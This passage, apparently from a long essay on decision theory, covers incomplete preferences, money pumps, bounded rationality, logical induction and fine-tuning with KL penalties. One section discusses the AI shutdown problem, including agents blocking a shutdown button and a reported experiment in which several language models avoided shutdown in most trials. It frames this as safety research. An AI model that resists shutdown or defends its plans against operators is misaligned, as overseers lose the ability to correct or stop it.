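The egg and the album don't meet this condition. The woman can compare the egg with the egg plus a million dollars, and she probably prefers the egg plus a million dollars to the album, but she can't compare the egg with the album. Petersen's limit therefore doesn't cover many ordinary preferential gaps.

### Several utility functions at once

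One utility function cannot describe a preferential gap, but several can. Robert Aumann studied utility without completeness in 1962. He showed that, under suitable conditions, some utility function still agrees with all the agent's preferences, though it also ranks pairs that the agent does not. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a whole set of utility functions can capture the preferences exactly. If an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a continuity condition, there is a set U of utility functions such that

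A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every u in U

The agent prefers one option to another only if no utility function in the set disagrees. Suppose one of the woman's functions gives the egg 100 and the album 80, a second gives the egg 80 and the album 100, and each dollar adds 1 on both functions. With an extra dollar, the egg is 21 ahead on the first function and 19 behind on the second, so she still prefers neither option. The egg would have to come with more than $20 to be ahead on both. Maxmin expected utility uses a set of probabilities instead, and it can always rank two options because it compares the lowest expected utility of each.

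In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell use such a set to argue that agents gain by completing their preferences. In their example, John and David share a pizza and trade it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no preference between either of these and anchovy. John vetoes trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes trades from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on half the days they start with mushroom and can trade it for anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and can trade it for pepperoni. They can accept or refuse each trade, so they have four possible policies.

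| Policy | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both trades | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only mushroom for anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only anchovy for pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Because of the vetoes, the pair refuses both trades. If they sign a contract to drop the vetoes, they eat anchovy as often as before but get pepperoni instead of mushroom, so both are better off. The pair then ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so its preferences are complete.

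If one kind of day is more common, John and David can randomise. Suppose they start with anchovy on 75% of days. Dropping both vetoes would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. If David drops his veto only a third of the time, his average rises to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell infer that incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent with them can do better by committing to complete ones. They offer this as an intuitive argument, not a full proof, and say it may fail if John and David disagree about how often each trade will come up.

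The gain depends on the pair having used vetoes. An agent that followed Petersen's rule would compare all four policies before the first trade. It would discard "refuse both" because "accept both" is better on both utility functions, and could then follow any of the other three. It would get the benefit of the contract without completing its preferences.

However, each of the three remaining policies fits some complete ranking of the toppings. Accepting both trades fits the contract, and the other two policies fit David's ranking and John's. Once the agent has chosen a policy, nobody could tell from its trades that its preferences were incomplete. A critic similarly objected in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that Petersen's rule moves all the trammelling to the first moment. Petersen replied that what matters is which plans the agent was free to choose at the start.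 The agent avoids exploitation whoever is right, because it loses nothing either way. The dispute matters more to Thornley's hope that preferential gaps could make AI systems safer.

### Incomplete preferences in people

Preferential gaps are difficult to observe, because someone who has to choose will choose something. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) let people choose between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds, or leave the decision to a random device. As the known odds improve step by step, a person with complete preferences should be indifferent at one step at most, and so should have reason to use the random device at most once. Many people used it repeatedly. The experiment is a version of the small-improvement test, but a wish to hedge against unknown odds could produce the same behaviour.

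Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let participants say when they could not rank two gambles. They based payments on preferences estimated from the participants' rankings, to give them a reason to answer honestly. About 40% of participants reported incomplete preferences, though not often. They did so about as much when the odds were known as when they were unknown, which suggests that they were more unsure about what they wanted than about how likely it was. Participants answered less consistently when they had to choose.

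Incomplete preferences may also explain some of the context effects in the previous section. In *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, Gerasimou (2012) models a person who chooses an option only if nothing on the list is better than it and something is worse. If she cannot rank two beers, she puts off the decision. Adding a decoy that is worse than the first beer gives her a reason to buy that beer. On this account, the decoy effect can occur without any change in her preferences, as long as she could not rank the two beers to begin with.

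### Whether incoherence is costly in practice

Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig reviewed research on human inconsistency in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016). They found little evidence that violating the rules of coherence makes people poorer, less healthy or less happy. People may be hard to exploit simply because they notice what is happening, as a professor probably would after paying three times to get her own contract back. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, an online discussion, suggests another reason, which is that the gains from each trade may be too small to be worth anyone's effort.

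There is some evidence on the other side. Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave a large sample of Dutch adults a series of budgeting choices and found that those who chose more consistently tended to be wealthier. But people who are careful with money may be both wealthier and more consistent, so the result does not show that inconsistency made anyone poor.

David Laibson and Leeat Yariv argued in 2007 that market competition also shields people with unusual preferences from many forms of exploitation. If one dean charges $20 for a change of contract, a rival can offer the same change for $15, and a third for $10. The price falls until it only covers the cost of the paperwork. You may still keep switching among the same contracts, but nobody makes much money from it. This depends on real competition, so a shopping agent that deals with a single dominant platform might not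 have that protection.

Language models have preferences that an opponent could exploit. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) used models' intransitive preferences to construct money pumps, and used the models' inconsistent probabilities to construct sets of bets that were certain to lose. They also tried to fix the problem by correcting the models' outputs afterwards. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model shops on someone's behalf, the user bears the loss. It also found that models' preferences change with how the options are presented, so a seller who controls the presentation might be able to make a model's preferences circular when they otherwise wouldn't be.

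How often this happens is less clear. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that language models must have some intransitive preferences because of how they predict words. That would mean a money pump exists, but not that anyone could find it or profit much from it. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's older Llama 2 and 3 models and found that they generally satisfied transitivity. Violations occurred only in versions tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations.

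Adam Bales examined the argument that advanced AI systems will act like expected-utility maximisers because they need to avoid exploitation. He concluded that it fails, but he thinks the way it fails helps in working out how to model such systems. A system has to avoid only the losses it is likely to meet, and its developers can remove a pattern of preferences that loses money without making every other preference consistent. Circular preferences are a plausible target for such repairs, but preferential gaps are much less so, because an agent can keep them and still avoid every foreseeable loss.

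### Using preferential gaps for shutdown

Thornley wants developers to create preferential gaps on purpose. He describes the shutdown problem as the problem of building an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In 2024 he proved a theorem that shows why this is hard. It assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, plans ahead and does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will try to stop the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects from continuing to run, and will try to press the button if it prefers what it expects from being shut down.

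An agent with complete preferences can lack a preference between two options only if it is exactly indifferent between them, and any small improvement to either option would end that indifference. A preferential gap can survive small improvements, as the egg and the album showed. Thornley therefore proposes agents that satisfy a condition called POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories). Such an agent can prefer one ten-minute run to another but has no preference between a ten-minute run and an hour-long one.

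Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, this agent ignores the effect of its actions on how long it will run. Suppose the agent collects coins, and blocking the shutdown button costs it one coin.

| | Coins in a short run | Coins in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 8 | 50% | 5.5 |
| Block the button | 2 | 7 | 90% | 6.5 |

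An agent that maximises expected coins blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long runs. Blocking loses a coin in both comparisons, so the agent leaves the button alone. The argument works only if blocking takes some effort or resources, as it nearly always does in practice.

To train such agents, Thornley and his colleagues have them play the same game many times and reduce the reward whenever an agent repeats a run length it has already chosen often. The agent earns most by varying the length at random while collecting as many coins as it can each time. The researchers then measure two things:

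Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average coins in runs of length l ÷ the most an agent could expect to collect in that length)

Both sums run over the possible lengths l, and P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

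*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in gridworlds, which are simple games on a grid of squares. An agent could make the game longer by moving onto a button. The trained agents scored close to the maximum for both neutrality and usefulness. So the reward produces the intended behaviour in small games, where nobody tries to switch the agent off while it is doing something valuable.

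Thorstad objects that such agents would perform badly. He compares them to a man who reasons that he should not pay his taxes, because he will be richer without paying whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley's agent similarly ignores how its actions affect the length of time it can work.

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
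| Always lengthens the game | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lengthens it half the time | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

If the long game offered 100 coins, the second agent would average only 50.5, and its usefulness score would still be 1. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss may be acceptable where people can decide how long a system should run. It would be more serious for a robot that has to recharge its own battery.

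Thorstad also doubts that developers need to accept this drawback, because an agent that cares about what people want can treat a request to shut down as evidence that continuing would be harmful. He discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Thorstad takes this as a sign that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. But the task was harmless, so the results are weak evidence of how a system with a strong reason to keep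 running would behave, and Thornley's proposal is meant for such systems.

The critic of Petersen's rule raised a different worry about shutdown. An agent might choose arbitrarily at the start between a plan in which the button is pressed and one in which it is not, and then defend its plan against the operators. Random choice between long and short runs would not prevent this. The further behaviour in the coin example would prevent it, because there the agent gives up nothing to change the length of its run, even after it has started on a long one. A high neutrality score does not show that an agent behaves this way, because it measures only how evenly the agent's runs divide between the possible lengths.

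## Deciding with limited computation

An agent that follows Petersen's rule compares all its plans before the first trade. If it expects ten offers, each of which it can accept or refuse, it has 1,024 plans to compare. With a hundred offers, it has more than 10³⁰ plans, too many for any computer to check one by one. In the expected-utility model, the agent picks the best option however long it would take to find.

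### Why exact maximisation is out of reach

Simon used chess to illustrate the problem. Both players can see the whole board and a game can end in only three ways, so a player with unlimited computation could work out the best move for certain. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, and looking eight moves ahead for each side means examining about 30¹⁶, or 4 × 10²³, lines of play. At a billion lines a second, that would take about 14 million years.

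A clever shortcut might still exist for many everyday decisions. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asked which utility functions allow one. His agent makes many risky decisions at once and cares about the whole list of results, x₁ to xₙ. It must choose in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. In the simplest version of his theorem, the results are interchangeable, as they are for an investor who does not mind which of her assets earns a dollar. If such an agent maximises expected utility in polynomial time, its utility function must be a plain sum:

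u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

If an agent's utility is a plain sum over its decisions, it can make each decision without thinking about the others, a habit economists call narrow choice bracketing. For an investor who cares only about her total income, a plain sum also makes every extra dollar worth the same, so she must be indifferent to risk. An investor who values each extra dollar less as her total grows, as Bernoulli thought people do, cannot always find her best portfolio in polynomial time.

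The theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. In a 2018 poll, 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed it.

A small example, adapted from Camara, shows the idea of the proof. A shopper orders apples, bananas and cherries, each from a northern or a southern supplier. She can eat only one fruit before the rest spoil, so her utility is 1 if anything arrives and 0 otherwise. Four kinds of weather are equally likely.

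| Fruit | Northern supplier delivers in | Southern supplier delivers in |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | sun, frost | rain |
| Bananas | sun | wind |
| Cherries | rain | wind, frost |

If she picks the more reliable supplier for each fruit, she orders northern apples and southern cherries. Then nothing arrives when it rains, whichever supplier she chooses for bananas, and her expected utility is 0.75. If she orders northern apples, southern bananas and northern cherries, something arrives in every kind of weather. The best supplier for cherries therefore depends on her other orders.

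Each kind of weather adds a condition of the form "this supplier or that one", and the shopper wants to meet as many conditions as possible. Computer scientists call this problem MAX 2-SAT, and no polynomial-time method can solve it unless P = NP. Camara shows how to turn any MAX 2-SAT problem into a choice like the shopper's, so a fast way to make these choices would also solve MAX 2-SAT quickly. His full proof does this for every symmetric utility function that is not a plain sum, using the function's interactions between decisions to encode the conditions.

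The theorem concerns how the work grows across all possible sets of options, so it does not rule out a quick answer in any particular case. A program could store that answer, for example. Some interactions between choices can also be handled with limited computation even when the results are not interchangeable. Someone can choose a city first and then decide separately about snow boots and petrol, because each purchase depends on the city but not on the other purchase.

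Camara's last result is more awkward for the axioms. Under a somewhat stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, Camara proves that for many goals a fast method can guarantee a fixed share of the best result or satisfy the expected-utility axioms, but not both. Suppose the shopper tosses a coin for each fruit, and two suppliers of different fruits could deliver in each kind of weather. She misses both a quarter of the time, so she eats with probability 0.75, even if there are a thousand fruits. With almost no computation, she guarantees herself at least three quarters of the best possible expected utility, but her choices are random and fit no utility function. Unlike the people Allais and Ellsberg defended, whose preferences break the axioms, Camara's agent has a goal that fits the axioms and breaks them in order to pursue it.

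### The value of one more calculation

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed to keep expected utility but include the cost of thinking. He called this type II rationality and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later worked out what it implies for a single calculation. A calculation is useful if it might lead the agent to a better action, so its value is

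VOC(c) = E[max Q′(a)] − max Q(a) − cost(c)

Here Q(a) is the agent's current estimate of the utility of action a, and Q′(a) is its estimate after calculation c. The agent doesn't yet know what the new estimates will be, so it averages over the possibilities. It should keep calculating as long as some calculation has positive value, and otherwise act.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a familiar route worth 50 units of utility, or a short cut worth 70 if it is open and 20 if it is blocked. The robot considers the two equally likely, so the short cut has an expected utility of 45 and the familiar route looks better. By analysing its camera images for 3 seconds, it could find out whether the short cut is open. Half the time it would switch and get 70, and half the time it would stay with 50, for an average of 60. If each second of delay costs 2, the value of the calculation is

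60 − 50 − (3 × 2) = 4

So the robot should do the analysis. If the analysis took 6 seconds, its value would be −2 and the robot should leave at once. If an open short cut were worth only 48, the analysis would waste time, because neither answer could change the robot's choice.

But considering one calculation at a time can lead to mistakes. Suppose the analysis has two stages of 2 seconds each, and the first reveals nothing until the second is complete. The first stage alone has a value of −4, so a robot that looks only one stage ahead leaves immediately, even though the two stages together have a value of 10 − 8 = 2. To avoid this mistake, the robot would have to compare whole sequences of calculations, and there are usually far more sequences than actions.

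Working out the value of a calculation also takes time. The robot could calculate whether that work is worthwhile, then whether this second calculation is worthwhile, and so on without end. Engineers usually stop this regress early. Their programs estimate the value of thinking with a crude formula that takes a short and predictable time, and count that time as part of the time spent thinking. Alternatively, engineers do the work in advance and store a rule, such as how far a chess program should look ahead. A satisficing agent does not need to estimate the value of further search, because it stops at the first option that is good enough.

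These methods can work well, but they don't explain why the agent should stop there. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes Good's own procedure for controlling a chess program as nearly practical but far from optimal. If rationality means thinking about each decision for exactly the right amount of time, a program that uses such a procedure is irrational, and so is every program that could replace it.

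### From actions to programs

Russell and Subramanian concluded that the standard applies to the wrong thing. A designer cannot choose an agent's actions or its thoughts one by one. The designer chooses a program, and the program produces both. They therefore score each program l that a machine M can run:

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) · U(h(l, M, E))

The sum runs over the environments E the agent might face, p(E) is the probability of E, and h is the history that results when the program runs on the machine in E. A program is bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine scores higher.

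A chess program that searches every line to the end would find the best move, but it could take 10⁵⁰ times longer than tournament rules allow. Although no program can always play the best move in time, some program must perform best within the time limit, because a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory, for example, can run about 2^67,000,000 different programs.

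This also ends the regress. The best program may contain a fixed rule for when to stop thinking, and it need not check each time whether the rule is right. The rule is justified because no other program does better overall. Russell and Subramanian compare this to the shift in ethics from judging individual acts by their consequences to judging rules that way.

They applied the idea to a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. It can choose from several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine must sort the current one using its best answer so far, or reject it if it has no answer.

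Suppose there are only two networks. The quick one takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, and the slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and any other result 0.

| Program | Chance of acting on the quick answer | Chance of acting on the slow answer | Expected utility |
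|---|---|---|---|
| Quick network only | 80% | 0% | 0.48 |
| Slow network only | 0% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Quick network, then slow | 50% | 30% | 0.57 |

Running both networks is best, even though the quick one delays the slow one. Russell and Subramanian simulated a larger version with 40 networks. The performance of both the best sequence and the best single network peaked at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable. They also proved that their method finds the best sequence, but only for a machine that runs networks in sequence and whose networks have known speed and accuracy.

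For more complicated machines, finding the single best program is probably hopeless, since a trivial change might always make a program slightly faster. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there is some fixed number k for which

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every rival program l′ and every n above some threshold. Here kM is the same machine made k times faster, and V* is a program's worst score in environments of complexity n. Such a program may need a faster computer to match its rivals, but it doesn't need a better design. The standard means little if k is enormous.

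A faster machine makes it possible to build a good program without knowing how urgent its decisions will be. The program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8, 16 and so on. If the deadline turns out to be 10 seconds, the program designed for 16 seconds is at least as good as the one designed for 10. Running all five takes at most 31 seconds, or less than 8 on a machine four times as fast, which is within the deadline. The same argument works for any deadline, so a fourfold increase in speed makes up for not knowing the deadline. In the mail-sorting simulation, a program of this kind on a machine four times as fast outperformed the specialised programs at every arrival rate tested.

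### The designer as maximiser

A critic could say that bounded optimality leaves expected utility theory unchanged. The definition contains a utility function and a set of probabilities, and the designer, instead of the agent, maximises expected utility when choosing the program.

Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as external to the agent and as part of the designer's problem. Anyone who thinks rationality does not require independence or completeness can raise the same objection about the designer's preferences. The designer also needs probabilities for the environments the agent will face, which are hard to assign in what Savage would have called a large world. The designer's computation is limited too. Nobody can search through all the programs that fit in 8 megabytes, so in practice designers look for good programs without knowing how far they are from the best. However,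 they only have to do that search once, while the program may make millions of decisions.

But when the designer does the maximising, the best program may contain no utilities or probabilities, and it may choose inconsistently. Camara's results suggest that it often will, because for many goals a fast program that obeys the axioms cannot guarantee any fixed share of the best result. They do not prove this, since his guarantees cover the worst case and bounded optimality takes an average. Still, a designer who accepts every axiom has a reason to build an agent that breaks some of them. Expected utility remains a standard for judging the agent, but it no longer reliably describes how the agent chooses.

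### Betting on digits of π

Savage's bet on a remote digit of π raises a different problem. The rules of arithmetic already fix the digit, and probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent that obeys the theory must therefore be certain of the digit before it calculates it. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Ian Hacking observed that Savage's difficulty applies to anything that follows from what a person already knows. For example, a programmer who has read all of a program's code may still be unsure whether it will crash.

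Even obeying the laws of probability takes computation, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains, so cautious estimates do not solve the problem. The laws require equal probabilities for any two logically equivalent statements, and discovering that two statements are equivalent may take years.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a less demanding theory called logical induction. Each day, a reasoner prices mathematical claims between $0 and $1, and a claim is worth $1 if it is true. The prices are the reasoner's probabilities for the claims. Imaginary traders, each a program that runs in polynomial time, buy and sell at those prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

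Suppose a claim pays a dollar if a particular remote binary digit of π is 1, and the reasoner keeps pricing such claims at 60 cents. As far as anyone knows, about half of these digits are 1 and no quick method predicts which. A trader that sells every such claim therefore makes 10 cents on average, and its profits grow without limit. To prevent this, the price has to settle near 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets the condition. It simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and sets each day's prices so that the traders together gain almost nothing from them.

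They proved that the prices converge and that the final prices obey the laws of probability, though the prices on any particular day may not. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory does not estimate how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

Logical induction also does not specify how an agent should act. The obvious approach, maximising expected utility with the inductor's probabilities, requires estimates of what would happen if the agent took each option. If the agent never takes an option, no trader can profit from correcting a wrong estimate about that option.

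### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the difficulty by judging an agent only on rewards it actually receives. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and has a list of hypotheses about how to make them. A hypothesis might be any program that runs within a set time limit. In each round, the agent does the following:

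1. Every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. It bids in an auction with its promise, but cannot bid more than its wealth.
2. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and its estimate of the reward.
3. The winner pays what it promised and receives the reward that the option actually produced.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. The total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit, so a poor one can always save enough to try again.

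Suppose in every round the agent can take 0.6 for certain or bet on a new remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.8 receives 0.5 on average, so it loses an average of 0.3 each time it wins the auction and soon cannot afford to bid. A hypothesis that recommends the sure option and promises 0.6 breaks even and can keep bidding, so the agent learns to take the sure 0.6. If the sure option paid only 0.4, a hypothesis that recommended the bet and promised 0.49 would make a small profit on average and outbid the one recommending the sure option.

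The auction is one way to satisfy a more general criterion. In the long run, the agent must not expect more than it gets on average. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and the rewards in those tests must fall further and further short of the promises.

From this criterion, Oesterheld and colleagues derived several results:

- If the agent can quickly identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, its average reward will eventually be at least that high. In the long run, it therefore cannot fall for money pumps that leave it with less.
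- If an option's rewards are unpredictable to any program as fast as the agent, the agent learns to value it at its average reward, as with the digits of π.
- The auction takes only slightly longer than the hypotheses it considers. No agent of this kind can be as fast as the whole class of hypotheses it tests.
- Two such agents playing a game can learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each would do better by defecting whatever the other did. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that it will.

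The criterion also handles a case that a logically omniscient agent cannot. One option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew which option it was going to choose would prefer the other, so it cannot both know its choice and choose the better option. The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues learns that the second option pays nothing whenever it takes it, so it chooses the first and gets 0.5.

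All these guarantees hold only in the limit. The agent may bet badly on π for a very long time, and the theory does not cover how to make a single bet on an unproved conjecture or how best to use ten hours of computing. It also accounts only for the immediate reward, not for how a choice affects later decisions. By contrast, Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimal program does as well as its machine allows from the start, but is usually too hard to find. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether their theory can improve real systems.

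### How long reasoning models think

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Every step takes time and money, so their developers face Good's problem. If training rewards only correct answers, stopping early earns the model no extra reward. Xingyu Chen, Jiahao Xu and colleagues gave an extreme example in their 2025 conference paper *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. When asked to add 2 and 3, the model QwQ-32B-Preview worked out the answer 13 times.

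On harder problems, models may stop too soon. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, kept a model thinking by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to finish, and its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 50% to 57%. Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models puzzles of increasing size. The models thought for longer as the puzzles grew, but thought less on the largest ones, even though they could have continued. Stopping was right if more thinking would not have produced a solution, and critics pointed out that some of the larger puzzles were impossible.

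Extra thinking can make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Aryo Gema and colleagues (2025) found tasks in which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details. In Russell and Wefald's theory, by contrast, a calculation can have a negative value only because of the time it takes, since an ideal agent would ignore a useless result.

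One remedy is to charge for thinking during training. In 2024 Nicolò De Sabbata, Theodore Sumers and Thomas Griffiths based a reward on the value of computation. It measured how much a piece of reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer, minus a cost that increased with its length. Their models used 20% to 37% fewer tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, with about the same performance. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user set the length instead:

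reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α × |requested length − actual length|

where α sets the penalty for missing the requested length. Both methods resemble Russell and Subramanian's approach more than Good's. The developers decide what thinking costs and search for a program that scores well, and the trained model does not have to calculate the value of each further step. How well it judges the time needed for an unfamiliar problem will depend on what it learned from the problems used in training.

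## Choice as a trade-off between utility and information cost

Good's proposal penalises an agent for each calculation, so the agent's designer has to know which calculations it could do and how long they take. Another approach ignores the individual calculations and penalises the agent according to how far thinking moves it from what it would have done without thinking. Ortega and Braun (2012) developed this idea with equations from statistical physics in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*.

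### A price for leaving the default

The agent starts with a default distribution p₀, which gives the probability that it would take each action without deliberating. It then moves to the distribution p that maximises

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from the default, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the agent keeps its default, and infinite if the agent sometimes takes an action that has zero probability under the default. Each unit of divergence subtracts 1/β from the objective, so a higher β means a smaller penalty for thinking.

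Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of options. The cost depends only on the probability of what remains, it is higher when that probability is lower, and narrowing in two steps costs the same in total as narrowing in one. Choosing one of eight equally likely actions therefore costs three times as much as choosing one of two. They compare this to compressing a gas at constant temperature, where each halving of the volume takes the same work. The comparison does not determine β, since turning over a coin and turning a train around both settle one yes-or-no question, but the train takes far more energy.

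The solution multiplies each default probability by the exponential of β times the action's utility:

p\*(x) = p₀(x)e^(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x)e^(βU(x))

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best distribution, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives U(x) = (1/β)(log[p\*(x)/p₀(x)] + log Z). Putting this into the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p\*(x)]

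The first term does not depend on p. The sum in the second term is the divergence of p from p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*. If the default gives every action the same probability, p\* is Boltzmann choice, a form of Luce's rule. Behaviour that looks like noisy maximisation can therefore be optimal for an agent whose objective penalises information use in this way.

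Suppose a diner orders pasta 80% of the time and curry 20% when she doesn't think about it. Tonight the pasta is worth 1 to her and the curry 2.

| β | Chance of curry | Expected utility | Information cost | Utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 1.22 | 0.01 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.40 | 0.11 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 97% | 1.97 | 0.29 | 1.68 |

As β approaches zero, she follows her default, which would be purely random if she had no habits. As β grows without limit, she always orders the curry, as expected utility theory requires. At β = 1 she still orders the worse dish most of the time, because raising the chance of curry further would add more information cost than utility.

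Solving this equation before ordering would be harder for her than choosing from the menu. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that avoids this. The diner thinks of a dish at random, with her default probabilities, and accepts it with probability e^(β(U − U\*)), where U\* is the utility of the best dish. If she rejects it, she thinks of another. At β = 1 she always accepts curry and accepts pasta 37% of the time. She ends up with curry in 40% of cases, as in the table, after considering two dishes on average. At β = 5 she considers about five. The number depends on how often good dishes come to mind, not on the length of the menu, so the method also works with a million options. She does need to know roughly how good the best dish could be.

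Ortega and Braun also interpret β as the number of options an agent inspects before taking the best one, but this holds only loosely. A diner who thinks of two dishes and takes the better one orders curry 36% of the time, whether the curry is slightly better or ten times better. Under the formula, the probability also depends on how much better the curry is. Their theorem shows that the two rules converge as the number of options inspected grows, but by then both nearly always lead to the best option.

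### The same formula in fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for diverging from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, examined this recipe, which was already common at the time. The trained model π should maximise its expected reward minus 1/β times its divergence from the original model π₀. (Papers on fine-tuning usually write β for this price, instead of 1/β.) For a text y with reward r(y), the best model is

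π\*(y) = π₀(y)e^(βr(y)) / Z

This is Ortega and Braun's solution with the original model as the default. If one answer earns 1 more unit of reward than another, training should multiply the odds of the first over the second by e^β. Rearranging the formula shows that the logarithm of π\*(y)/π₀(y) equals β times the reward plus a constant, which is why KTO can use a logarithm of this kind as an implicit reward.

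Without the penalty, the best model would produce only the text with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be undesirable even if the reward measured quality perfectly, because the model would answer every request for a poem with the same poem. They interpret training with the penalty as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

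Developers can use the parallel to see what model the penalised objective would ideally produce. For example, that ideal model never produces a text to which the original model gave zero probability, however high the text's reward. But the parallel is not evidence that the trained model saves effort. Generating a word takes the same amount of computation however far training has moved the word's probability. Developers set the penalty to keep the model's writing fluent and varied, whereas the cost in Ortega and Braun's model represents the agent's own limits.

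Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not explain why, in one set of experiments, reward rose during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. The penalty may also matter less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a study by Leo Gao and colleagues, who used one model to score another's answers. For the same divergence, an explicit penalty gave higher scores than stopping training early, but the answers were no better by the true measure of quality.

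*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) found that models still miss high-value answers after developers have aligned them with a goal. In one test, a judge model compared each answer with one that people had preferred, and awarded 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.49, while a much larger model standing in for the ideal averaged 0.71. This gap does not show whether training missed the penalised optimum, because a model at that optimum would also give some lower-scoring answers.

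### Rational inattention

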